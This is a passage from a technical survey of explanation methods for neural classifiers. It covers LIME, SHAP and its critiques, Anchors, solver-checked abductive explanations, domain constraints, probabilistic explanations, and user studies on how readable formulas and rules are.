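Now x2 counts against c1, as it should, but the fitted model is positive at (0, 4, 3), which would mean c1, while the network assigns c2. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that LIME's local coverage is unclear, especially in regions it has not seen. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) reports that LIME's creators later acknowledged that the method does not measure its fidelity to the network.

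A surrogate decision tree imitates the network over the whole feature space. It is trained to predict the classes that the network assigns to many inputs. LIME-SUP, a variant of LIME, uses a decision tree algorithm to divide the space into neighbourhoods and builds a local model for each.

The propositional formula from the previous section that agrees with the network on 95.5 per cent of the cube is also a small decision tree. It assigns c1 if x1 ≥ 1.5, otherwise c1 if x2 < 2, otherwise c1 if x3 ≥ 1.5, and otherwise c2. Each of the tree's four leaves is a box, so we can test each one as an interval explanation. All four fail, so a tree can agree with the network on most of the cube without any of its leaves being correct throughout. For example, the first leaf contains (1.5, 4, 0), which the network assigns to c2.

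### SHAP

SHAP divides a model's output among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. The calculation starts from a characteristic function v, which gives every set S of features a value. SHAP takes v(S) to be the average output over all inputs that agree with the sample on the features in S. With m features, the score of feature i is

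    Σ  |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!  ·  ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In other words, we add the features one at a time, note how much v changes when i joins, and average over all possible orders.

In the running example, we count c1 as 1 and c2 as 0 and assume that inputs are spread evenly over the cube. Then v(S) is the share of points classified as c1 among those that agree with (1, 1, 3) on S. It is 91.1 per cent if S is empty, 84.4 per cent for x1 alone, 98.3 per cent for x2 alone, 99.9 per cent for x3 alone, and 100 per cent for any two features. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the other methods.

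| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of o1 − o2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear fit over the whole cube | 5.2 | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| SHAP for o1 − o2 | −4.28 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| SHAP for the class | −0.019 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

The gradient is largest for x1, but both SHAP scores for x1 are negative. The two results are compatible. Raising x1 favours c1, but the sample's value of 1 is low for a feature that goes up to 4, so c1 is less common among points with x1 = 1 than in the cube as a whole. In the last two rows, judging by the absolute size of the scores, x1 matters most for the difference between the outputs but least for the class.

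### Does SHAP rank features wrongly?

Earlier critics of SHAP had mostly looked at errors in its estimates. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, and they show that an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

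Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A model with two yes/no features outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 for x2 = 0 and 3/2 for x2 = 1. The sample is (1, 1). Since x1 = 1 guarantees the output, x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The average output is 3/4 overall, 1 if x1 = 1, and 5/4 if x2 = 1, so the scores are

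    x1:  ½(1 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 5/4) = 0
    x2:  ½(5/4 − 3/4) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.

The only feature that matters for this output gets a score of zero, and the other feature gets the entire attribution. The example uses numerical outputs because some of the earlier examples used class numbers, and one could object that the average of class 1 and class 7 is meaningless. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to regression models more generally.

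It is unknown how often such misrankings occur. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they exist for Boolean functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common those functions are. Its examples were built to show the flaw, so they provide little evidence about the networks people train.

A defender of SHAP could reply that the scores measure how much, on average, learning a feature's value changes the output we should expect. If we know nothing about an input, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. Learning that x1 = 1 raises it if we don't know x2 and lowers it by the same amount if we do, so the contributions of x1 cancel. On this view the scores are correct and "relevance" is a different concept. The critics' best answer is that people use the scores to find out what a prediction depends on, and at (1, 1) nobody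 can alter the output without changing x1, the feature with a score of zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also considers the objection that explanations could be defined as the smallest sufficient sets instead of the minimal ones. Most of the critics' examples have only one explanation, so the new definition would not affect them.

Létoffé and colleagues would keep Shapley values but replace the characteristic function, which they blame for the problem, with one based on logical explanations. The simplest such function sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise. With this function, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0 in the two-feature model. In the running example, fixing any two features guarantees c1, so each feature scores 1/3. These scores agree with the abductive explanations by design, but computing v requires a proof for each set of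 features.

### Anchors

LIME's creators went on to develop Anchors, which returns a rule instead of scores. For an iris flower that a classifier identified as versicolor, Rocha Filho and colleagues give the example

    sepal width ≤ 3.0 ∧ petal length > 1.5.

Such a rule describes a box, like an interval explanation, but makes a weaker claim. Its *precision* is the probability that a random input satisfying the rule gets the same class as the sample. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the method, which estimates precision by sampling and looks for the shortest rule whose precision is high enough. *MAnchors* (2025) gives a newer formulation, in which the method chooses the rule that covers the most inputs among those whose precision reaches a threshold with high probability. The default threshold is 95 per cent.

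The claim therefore extends beyond the sampled points, but only as a success rate for inputs from the same distribution. In the running example, the rule x1 ≥ 1 has a precision of 97.1 per cent if inputs are spread evenly. It covers 75 per cent of the cube, whereas no interval explanation containing (1, 1, 3) can cover more than 39.6 per cent. But the rule has exceptions such as (1, 4, 0), and like McMillan's Bayesian interpolants, it could fail for most inputs from a different distribution.

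The search for a rule can also go wrong. In a test on text, *A Sea of Words* (2022) found the word "indie" in four anchors although the model did not depend on that word. The likely cause is the approximate search in the default implementation, since an exhaustive search cannot produce this error. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) uses a constraint solver to find the best rule of a given length for a set of samples. This improves the search but does not prove that the rule holds for the model beyond those samples. Rules of length five were wrong for less than 20 per cent of inputs on 20 of 25 benchmarks.

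### Checking the rules with a solver

A solver can check a heuristic explanation as it checks an abductive one, with a single query for a counterexample. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They explained every distinct instance in five datasets with both LIME and Anchors. LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, so they set it to the number in a proved explanation.

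| Dataset | LIME: counterexample exists | Anchors: counterexample exists | Average length, Anchors | Average length, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On four of the datasets, most explanations from either method had a counterexample. Anchors' explanations were usually shorter than the proved ones because they left out features that a guarantee requires. On the lending data, where one or two features were nearly always enough for a guarantee, Anchors' explanations almost never had a counterexample.

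The figures are less damning than they look because they count the explanations with at least one exception without measuring how many exceptions each one has. A rule with 95 per cent precision is allowed to have some. The test compares Anchors with its informal description, which *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes: "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". This is the definition of an abductive explanation, and readers who take it literally will trust the rules too much.

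Some counterexamples are also ordinary inputs. Anchors explained the classification of a pit viper as a reptile by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model correctly classified it as an amphibian.

Ignatiev and colleagues repair a failed heuristic explanation with the usual deletion algorithm, but they try to free the features outside the explanation first, which tends to keep as many of the original features as possible. The repaired explanation for the pit viper keeps "no milk" and "no fins" and adds that the animal has a backbone, a tail, no feathers and no legs. Repairs took less than half a second on average for four of the datasets and about eight seconds for the credit data.

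### Inputs that never occur

The strongest objection to formal guarantees is that an explanation has to hold for every combination of feature values in the domain, including combinations that never occur. Ruling out counterexamples that can't occur takes extra conditions, which make the explanation longer or make it cover fewer of the inputs people care about.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with census data. One explanation of a high-income prediction lists a person's education, occupation, marital status (married) and relationship (husband). Marital status is redundant because every husband is married. But the solver isn't given this fact, so it keeps marital status in the explanation because the model would classify some unmarried husbands differently.

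We can fix this by adding what we know about the features to the encoding. In the running example, suppose that x2 never exceeds x3 by more than 1. We add the atom x2 ≤ x3 + 1 to the description of the domains, and the query stays in linear real arithmetic. Now 4x2 is at most 4x3 + 4, so the exact rule holds whenever 6x1 + x3 ≥ 4. Fixing x1 = 1, or just requiring x1 ≥ 2/3, is then enough to guarantee c1, where two features were necessary before.

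Yu and colleagues automatically extract such constraints from the training data, as if–then rules that no training example violates. They tested the effect of the constraints on three kinds of models, including binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. For these networks, the average size of the smallest abductive explanation fell from 7.5 features to 3.0 on the census data and from 7.0 to 4.0 on the recidivism data. They also proved that every minimal abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints, so adding constraints never makes the smallest explanation larger.

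Contrastive explanations, which name a minimal set of features whose change can alter the class, became longer instead. Without constraints, changing someone's marital status to "married" might be enough to alter the class, even if their relationship remained "not in family", but the constraints require both to change. For the networks on the census data, the average size rose from 1.4 to 2.2 features. The longer explanations are more useful because the changes they describe are less likely to be impossible.

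Many more of the heuristic methods' explanations also counted as correct under the constraints. The table shows how many were correct for binarised networks, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | Over all inputs | Under the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | 6.6% | 70.1% |

So a large share of the explanations that failed over all inputs failed only because of combinations that the data rule out. SHAP's lead, however, may be partly due to the fact that it scores every feature and Yu and colleagues counted all those whose scores supported the prediction. An explanation that fixes more features is more easily correct, and most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

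This kind of guarantee depends on how well its constraints hold. Each extracted rule held, on average, for about 99 per cent of the test instances, but there were around 2,000 rules per dataset, so an unusual person may well break some of them. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules each explanation depends on. A user can check these few rules, and the guarantee holds for every input that satisfies them, even if it breaks others.

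Constraints help less with images, since no short list of rules separates handwritten digits from noise. Distance-restricted explanations avoid most of the noise by staying close to the sample, but they also exclude most other digits. Unrealistic inputs can still matter, because an attacker may create them on purpose and a network in use may receive combinations that its training data lacked. The sampling methods LIME and SHAP also test artificial combinations of values. Yu and colleagues point out that this leaves them open to attack, since a model can behave differently on artificial inputs and so hide how it treats real ones.

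### Guarantees that allow exceptions

A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set of features for which the model predicts the same class with at least a chosen probability when they are fixed at the sample's values, allowing a limited share of counterexamples. Unlike Anchors, methods for finding such sets can compute the probability exactly if the model is simple enough.

In the running example, these probabilities are the values of v from the SHAP calculation. With a threshold of 95 per cent, either x2 = 1 or x3 = 3 is enough on its own, whereas a full guarantee needs two features. The network assigns c1 to 91.1 per cent of the cube, so with a threshold of 90 per cent the empty set is enough, and the explanation would be correct but useless. The threshold therefore has to be well above the share of the cube that the network assigns to the class.

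Small sufficient sets are also harder to compute, because adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. Fixing x1 = 1, for example, lowers the probability of c1 from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. This never happens with ordinary abductive explanations, and the deletion algorithm relies on that. When the algorithm stops because no single feature can be freed, a much smaller set might still qualify.

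*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) applies the idea to decision trees, where one can add up the probabilities of the leaves. For most instances, the explanations had seven features, give or take two, and were noticeably shorter than the tree's own path to the decision. Anchors produced longer and less precise explanations, which often included features that were not on the path. For a neural network, the same calculation requires measuring the volume of a high-dimensional region with many flat faces, which is far harder.

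Probabilities alone don't solve the problem of implausible inputs either. If we treat all inputs as equally likely, nearly all images are noise, so an explanation with 99 per cent precision may still be wrong about every digit. The probability has to be calculated over realistic inputs, and nobody has an exact formula for their distribution.

### Cost and model size

The methods differ in what they need to know about the network as well as in how much they compute.

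| Method | Needs | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | weights | one forward and one backward pass |
| LIME | outputs | many runs of the network and a linear fit |
| SHAP | outputs | averages for 2^m sets of features if exact, so usually estimated |
| Anchors | outputs | repeated sampling for each candidate rule |
| Surrogate tree | outputs | many runs, but only once for the whole network |
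| Abductive explanation | weights | about one solver call per feature |
| Interpolation | weights | one solver call |

For small models, proofs can be faster than feature scores or sampled rules. Yu and colleagues computed an abductive explanation of a binarised network in 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. But their largest networks had hidden layers of only 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons. On boosted trees, SHAP was faster, taking 6 milliseconds compared with 80 for the proofs.

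The order reverses as networks grow. Sampling time grows roughly in proportion to a network's depth, while a solver's running time can grow exponentially. Proofs exist for the 14-layer networks and the ResNet described earlier, but those for the ResNet cover only small perturbations. Gradients can be computed for any network trainable by backpropagation, and LIME or Anchors can explain a model on someone else's server.

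Explanations of image classifiers that are proved correct are not necessarily longer than those based on sampling. Kolárik and colleagues say that VeriX gives more compact explanations than Anchors and LIME on handwritten digits and traffic signs, though their own explanations are far longer than VeriX's.

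## How readable the formulas are

A proved explanation is of little use to a doctor who cannot follow it. Labbaf and colleagues, who developed SpEXplAIn, note among their lessons that the formulas from Generalize are "too complicated to read". Leopardi and colleagues also call the formulas unreadable, and they extract something simpler from each one, such as a line segment, an image or a volume.

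### Many terms, many features and no units

An average unsimplified explanation of the heart-attack network has 51 equations and inequalities over 13 features, so it can contain 663 coefficients. For the digit classifier, 209 inequalities over 784 pixels can contain 163,856. Full reduction leaves the "strong" heart formulas with an average of 3.8 inequalities, which can still contain about 49 coefficients.

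Labbaf and colleagues tried the built-in simplification commands of two widely used SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5, and found them insufficient. These commands produce an equivalent formula, so they must keep every inequality that affects the set of points. Reduce is more effective because it may delete such an inequality, as long as the formula still guarantees the class.

The coefficients also lack units. Suppose that ages run from 30 to 80 and cholesterol from 100 to 600 mg/dl, that we rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and that a formula contains the atom

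    0.6·age + 0.3·cholesterol ≥ 0.5.

The sum on the left adds years to milligrams per decilitre, so only the trade-off between the two is meaningful. One year is 1/50 of the age range and contributes 0.012, while 1 mg/dl contributes 0.0006, so a year counts as much as 20 mg/dl. A reader needs the ranges to work this out, and the result holds only for this atom. If another atom in the same conjunction has a negative coefficient for age, a higher age makes this atom easier to satisfy and the other one harder.

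### Slices and projections

The usual remedy is to plot two features at a time. A slice fixes all the other features at the sample's values and shows which values of the two plotted features satisfy the formula. A projection shows every pair of values that satisfies the formula for at least one choice of values for the other features.

Slicing also simplifies the formula itself. With x3 fixed at 1, the interpolant (2x1 + x3 ≥ 7) ∧ (x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 2) from Labbaf and colleagues' footnote becomes

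    x1 ≥ 3 ∧ x1 − x2 ≥ 1 ∧ x3 = 1,

which is easier to read but applies only where x3 is 1. Kolárik and colleagues describe slices as precise for the chosen features but of very limited use for conclusions about the others. Projections take every feature into account. Computing them exactly requires quantifier elimination, which is expensive, though linear programming can approximate them.

Projections can make a region look much larger than it is. In the running example, the network assigns about 9 per cent of the cube to c2, yet all three projections of c1's region onto two features are full squares, so they give no sign that c2 exists. The projection onto x1 and x2 is full because, when x3 = 4, 6x1 + 5x3 is at least 20 and 4x2 is at most 16. Setting x1 = 4 has the same effect for x2 and x3, as does setting x2 = 0 for x1 and x3.

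The slice for x1 and x2 through the sample (1, 1, 3) leaves out some points of c2, but only in a tiny corner where x1 is below 1/6 and x2 is above 3.75. If we fix x3 at 0 instead of 3, c2 takes up a third of the square. So a slice is correct for the values at which it fixes the other features, but can be quite wrong for different values.

Labbaf and colleagues ran into the first problem when they plotted explanations for the heart-attack network. The projections of the "weaker" explanations always covered the whole rectangle, although the explanations did not cover the whole feature space. They recommend using projections to compare explanations with one another, and slices to compare an explanation with the decision boundary. The boundary within a slice is easy to estimate by running the network on a grid of points.

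Someone also has to choose the features. Thirteen features make 78 pairs, which a patient reader could look through, but 784 pixels make 306,936.

A doctor who sees a readable slice can question the relation it shows, but could hardly do so from 51 inequalities. In one of their plots, Labbaf and colleagues find that the network assigns a high risk of heart attack as age increases and blood pressure *decreases*. They present this among relations that resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors normally regard high blood pressure as the risk factor. The relation may hold only for that patient's other 11 values, or it may reflect a coincidence in the data.

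### The longest segment inside a region

Leopardi and colleagues look for the longest line segment in the impact space and call it the maximum diameter. They use only explanations with a convex impact space, so every point on the segment satisfies the formula and the segment is itself a correct explanation.

In theory, both ends of the longest segment are corners of the region, but a region in 13 dimensions can have an enormous number of corners. Rather than checking them all, the algorithm tries a fixed number of random pairs of points on the region's surface and keeps the pair that is furthest apart, so a longer segment may exist.

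For age (X1) and cholesterol (X5), both rescaled, one of the resulting formulas is

    (0.3 ≤ X1 ≤ 1) ∧ (X5 = −0.096X1 + 0.24).

With the ranges assumed above, the segment covers ages 45 to 80, over which cholesterol falls from about 206 to 172 mg/dl, or roughly 1 mg/dl per year. That is easy to understand, but a segment has no volume, so a 60-year-old satisfies the formula only with a cholesterol level of exactly 191.2 mg/dl. The segment also comes from a two-dimensional snapshot, apparently a slice, so the guarantee holds only when the other 11 features have the sample's values, a condition the printed formula omits.

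Leopardi and colleagues interpret a long segment as a linear relation between features along which the class stays the same. This works well for narrow regions. In the earlier network that assigns c2 where |x1 − x2| < 1, the c2 region is a diagonal strip whose longest segment, x1 = x2, expresses the relation correctly.

In a wide region, the direction of the segment may come from the shape of the feature space rather than the network. The longest segments in the prism x1 + x3 ≥ 4 are two diagonals of the cube, from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 4) and from (4, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 4). As x1 falls, x2 rises along the first and falls along the second. The explanation does not contain x2, so neither relation comes from the network.

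To detect meaningless segments, Leopardi and colleagues measure the length of the impact space in many directions. If the variance of the lengths is below 2 per cent, they classify the space as roughly spherical and treat the relation as insignificant. Four of the explanations in their heart-attack figure are insignificant by this test. The prism would not be classified as spherical, because it is much longer in some directions than in others.

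### The darkest image that satisfies the formula

For digits, Leopardi and colleagues compute the minimum-norm point, the point of the impact space closest to the origin, which quadratic programming can find. Since black pixels have the value 0, this point is in effect the darkest image that satisfies the explanation. They consider the pixels that are still bright in this image relevant to the classification.

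The "strong" explanations gave dense, recognisable digits, while the "weak" ones gave sparse, fuzzy patterns. Leopardi and colleagues conclude that strong explanations suit images better, and Kolárik and colleagues conclude the same from pictures of a 6.

The running example suggests a less flattering reason for the difference. A picture is more recognisable partly because its formula covers fewer inputs. A weaker formula allows more points, including darker ones, so its minimum-norm picture is fainter. For the sample (1, 1, 3), the minimum-norm point is (2, 0, 1) for the "strong" interpolant and (1, 0, 0.5) for the "mid" interpolant, while the "weak" interpolant allows points arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0). A formula that fixed every pixel would give the clearest picture, the original digit, but would apply to no other image.

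The image also doesn't show which features have to stay low. In the running example, x2 is 0 at all of these points, as it would be if it were irrelevant, even though a high x2 makes the network switch to c2. Similarly, the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 are black in the image, just like the irrelevant background.

Leopardi and colleagues stress that the minimum-norm point, unlike a saliency map, is still an explanation that guarantees the class. The guarantee holds, but only for one image, and running the network on that image would establish the same thing.

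### Relative volume

The third summary is the share of the feature space that satisfies the formula. Leopardi and colleagues estimate it by drawing random points from the space and counting how many satisfy the formula. The averages for the heart-attack network were as follows.

| Algorithm | Share of the whole feature space | Share of a two-feature snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 0.0000077 | 0 |
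| mid | 0.000344 | 0.34 |
| weak | 0.0035 | 0.49 |

An average "weak" explanation has about ten times the volume of a "mid" one and about 450 times that of a "strong" one. The volumes look tiny because there are 13 dimensions. A box covering 65 per cent of each feature's range would have about the same volume as the average "weak" explanation, and one covering 40 per cent would be close to the "strong" average.

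The zero in the last column indicates that the snapshots are slices, since the projection of a region with positive volume has a positive area. The value may be zero because the "strong" algorithm places its boundaries through the sample, as with the thresholds 5 and 17 in the running example. In a two-dimensional slice, these boundaries become dozens of lines through one point, and the areas they allow may overlap only at that point.

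The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of random points. These are the figures for "mid" explanations:

| Random points | Error, all features | Time | Error, two features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 3.6 s | 3% | 2.3 s |
| 1,000,000 | 7% | 10.2 s | 0.5% | 6.3 s |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 97.3 s | 0.02% | 51.2 s |

Leopardi and colleagues report similar numbers for the other algorithms, which is surprising for "strong". Of ten million random points, only about 77 would satisfy an explanation of average "strong" volume, and a count that small typically has an error of about 11 per cent. An error of that size hardly matters when volumes differ by a factor of 450, but it would matter when comparing two "strong" explanations.

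The method fails for images. An explanation that allowed each of 784 pixels half of its range would have a relative volume of about 10^−236, so no feasible number of random points would hit it.

Volume can rank explanations that implication cannot, including explanations of different samples that do not overlap. But it does not show where an explanation applies, so two explanations of equal volume may cover entirely different patients. Volume is also zero if any feature is fixed. For such cases, Kolárik and colleagues suggest comparing the number of fixed features first, then the volume over the remaining features.

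### When generality costs readability

Kolárik and colleagues consider readability and generality the two main aspects of an explanation's quality and say that they often conflict. Deleting an inequality from a conjunction, however, can improve both, because it shortens the formula and either enlarges its impact space or leaves it unchanged. The average heart explanation is therefore longer than its generality requires, since Reduce can delete most of its inequalities.

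The conflict begins when deleting any further inequality would break the guarantee. To cover more, the formula then needs different inequalities or an "or", as it does for the two triangles where |x1 − x2| ≥ 1.

Kolárik and colleagues suggest measuring readability by the number of terms, features or characters in a formula. These are easy to count, but experiments with people are needed to test whether a low count helps readers.

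### How length and structure affect readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how people use decision sets, which are lists of if–then rules with "and" and "or" but no numbers. The rules described fictional aliens' food preferences or the medicines that suited them, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. There were three kinds of task: working out the system's recommendation (simulation), checking whether a given recommendation followed from the rules (verification), and deciding whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was correct (counterfactual).

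The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and kept 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. They measured how various changes affected the time taken to reach a correct answer:

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| one more term in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| one more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
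| concepts written out in the lines, not defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| one more repetition of each condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The effects of the intermediate concepts were statistically significant in both settings, but the effects of repetition were not significant in either. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which put accuracy before speed, so that harder rules slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have contributed.

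*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan et al., 2018) reports an earlier round of these experiments. Longer explanations and separately defined concepts also slowed people down in that round, again with little effect on accuracy. Extra lines had the largest effect on response time, whereas new concepts did in the 2019 experiments. The ranking of the factors is therefore less certain than the finding that each can slow people down.

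Linear inequalities probably take much longer than one second per line to read. Someone reading a decision set can scan for the line that mentions the alien's symptoms and skip the rest. In a conjunction of inequalities, every line applies, and checking one by hand may take 13 multiplications. A computer can do the check instantly, but this doesn't amount to a person reading the formula.

Giving a recurring sum a name such as "risk score" and reusing it shortens a formula, but the result on concepts suggests that this may slow the reader down. The evidence is mixed, since Lage and colleagues also cite a study in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

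Counterfactual questions took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than simulation and produced more errors. They are harder still with a space explanation, because the formula is only a sufficient condition, so a patient whose values change may no longer satisfy it and yet keep the same class. Lage and colleagues mention a study of a recommendation system in which Kulesza and colleagues distinguished the soundness of an explanation ("nothing but the truth") from its completeness ("the whole truth"). Completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. Space explanations are proven to be sound but are usually far from complete.

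### Inequalities over several features

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment closest to these formulas. It compared four ways of presenting a classifier for credit scoring: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules. An ordinary rule tests each feature separately, while the conditions of an oblique rule are linear inequalities over several features, like the atoms of a space explanation. Users answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and Lage and colleagues report that users also preferred them.

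Lage and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska, which found that people preferred decision trees without oblique splits. Both results favour conditions on separate features, as in interval explanations. In a space explanation, however, one slanted inequality may cover a region that would otherwise take many boxes. Neither preference nor accuracy on small models shows which of the two people would handle better.

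### Checking formal specifications

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check formulas in signal temporal logic, which state when inequalities about changing quantities must hold, for example "z < 1.69 at every moment between 470 and 491". The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a formula that restricted the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win the game, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

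On average, the participants answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. The participants leaned towards this answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose.

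People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with the field. Neither the presentation (raw formula, English with indented lines or decision tree) nor the complexity (17 to 49 symbols) made a significant difference. Participants were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

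Part of this difficulty does not arise with space explanations, because quantifier-free formulas have no quantifiers over time, such as "at every moment". More importantly, the participants had to judge a claim about all plans that satisfy a formula, whereas for a space explanation a solver proves the corresponding claim about all inputs. The experiment is therefore a good reason to leave the proof to a machine.

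But a proof covers only what the network does, and people still have to judge whether that is sensible. Kolárik and colleagues say that readability matters in the natural sciences, where an expert checks whether the rules agree with existing knowledge. If experts approach this form of validation as Siu and colleagues' participants did, they will accept most of what they see, including the mistakes, and feel confident about it. Attaching a proof to the formula might make this worse. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from clinical decision software made users trust the software more but also rely on it too much.

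Siu and colleagues also discuss two older results about formal notation that did not involve the game. In one, students in a course on specification and verification recognised the symbols of the language Z 89 per cent of the time but interpreted logical implications correctly only 79 per cent of the time. In the other, computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. A doctor reading an inequality about age and cholesterol might likewise rely on what she knows about patients instead of what the inequality means.

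### Removing and grouping details

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) studied explanations produced by a logic program. Participants saw two examples of a category such as slow-growing cacti, each with an explanation like "many arms, short height, few spines, has flowers, thick stem". They then classified six new cacti without explanations. They did the same for flowers and mushrooms.

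One group saw full explanations. For the other three, the researchers removed details that didn't affect the classification, grouped values with the same effect (for example, "water or mud" as a flower's habitat), or did both. The paper reports 99 participants, although its four groups add up to 97.

Grouping significantly raised accuracy compared with full explanations, with or without removal, but removal alone did not. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). The group given both changes answered significantly faster than both the group given full explanations and the group given grouping only. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the gain in speed to removal, but they report no significant difference in time between removal alone and full explanations, so the gain may depend on the combination. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

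Removal resembles what Reduce does to a conjunction, so the study gives some reason to expect reduced formulas to be quicker to use. Grouping is similar to interval explanations, which replace a single value with a range that has the same effect. An inequality over several features groups *combinations* of values, which the experiment did not test.

Participants classified 82 per cent of the positive cases correctly but only 70 per cent of the negative ones. To recognise a negative case, they had to notice that it failed one of the conditions. This reasoning was valid in the experiment because the conditions were both sufficient and necessary for the class, but it would often be wrong if applied to a space explanation. Readers used to ordinary rules may well make this mistake, and shortening the formula would not prevent it.

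### No tests with users of space explanations

Labbaf and colleagues write that their explanations are more meaningful to users than earlier ones, and Leopardi and colleagues write that their geometric summaries make the formulas useful to physicians who know no logic. Neither paper reports a test with users, a common omission in the field. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

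Such a test can be simple. *VisionLogic* (2025) includes an online study of five to seven minutes in which participants look at images, explanations and a model's outputs, and learn to predict what the model will output. The same design would work for patients' records and formulas if participants had a third answer, "the explanation does not settle it", for inputs outside the impact space. Otherwise the test would penalise participants who correctly conclude nothing from a failed condition.
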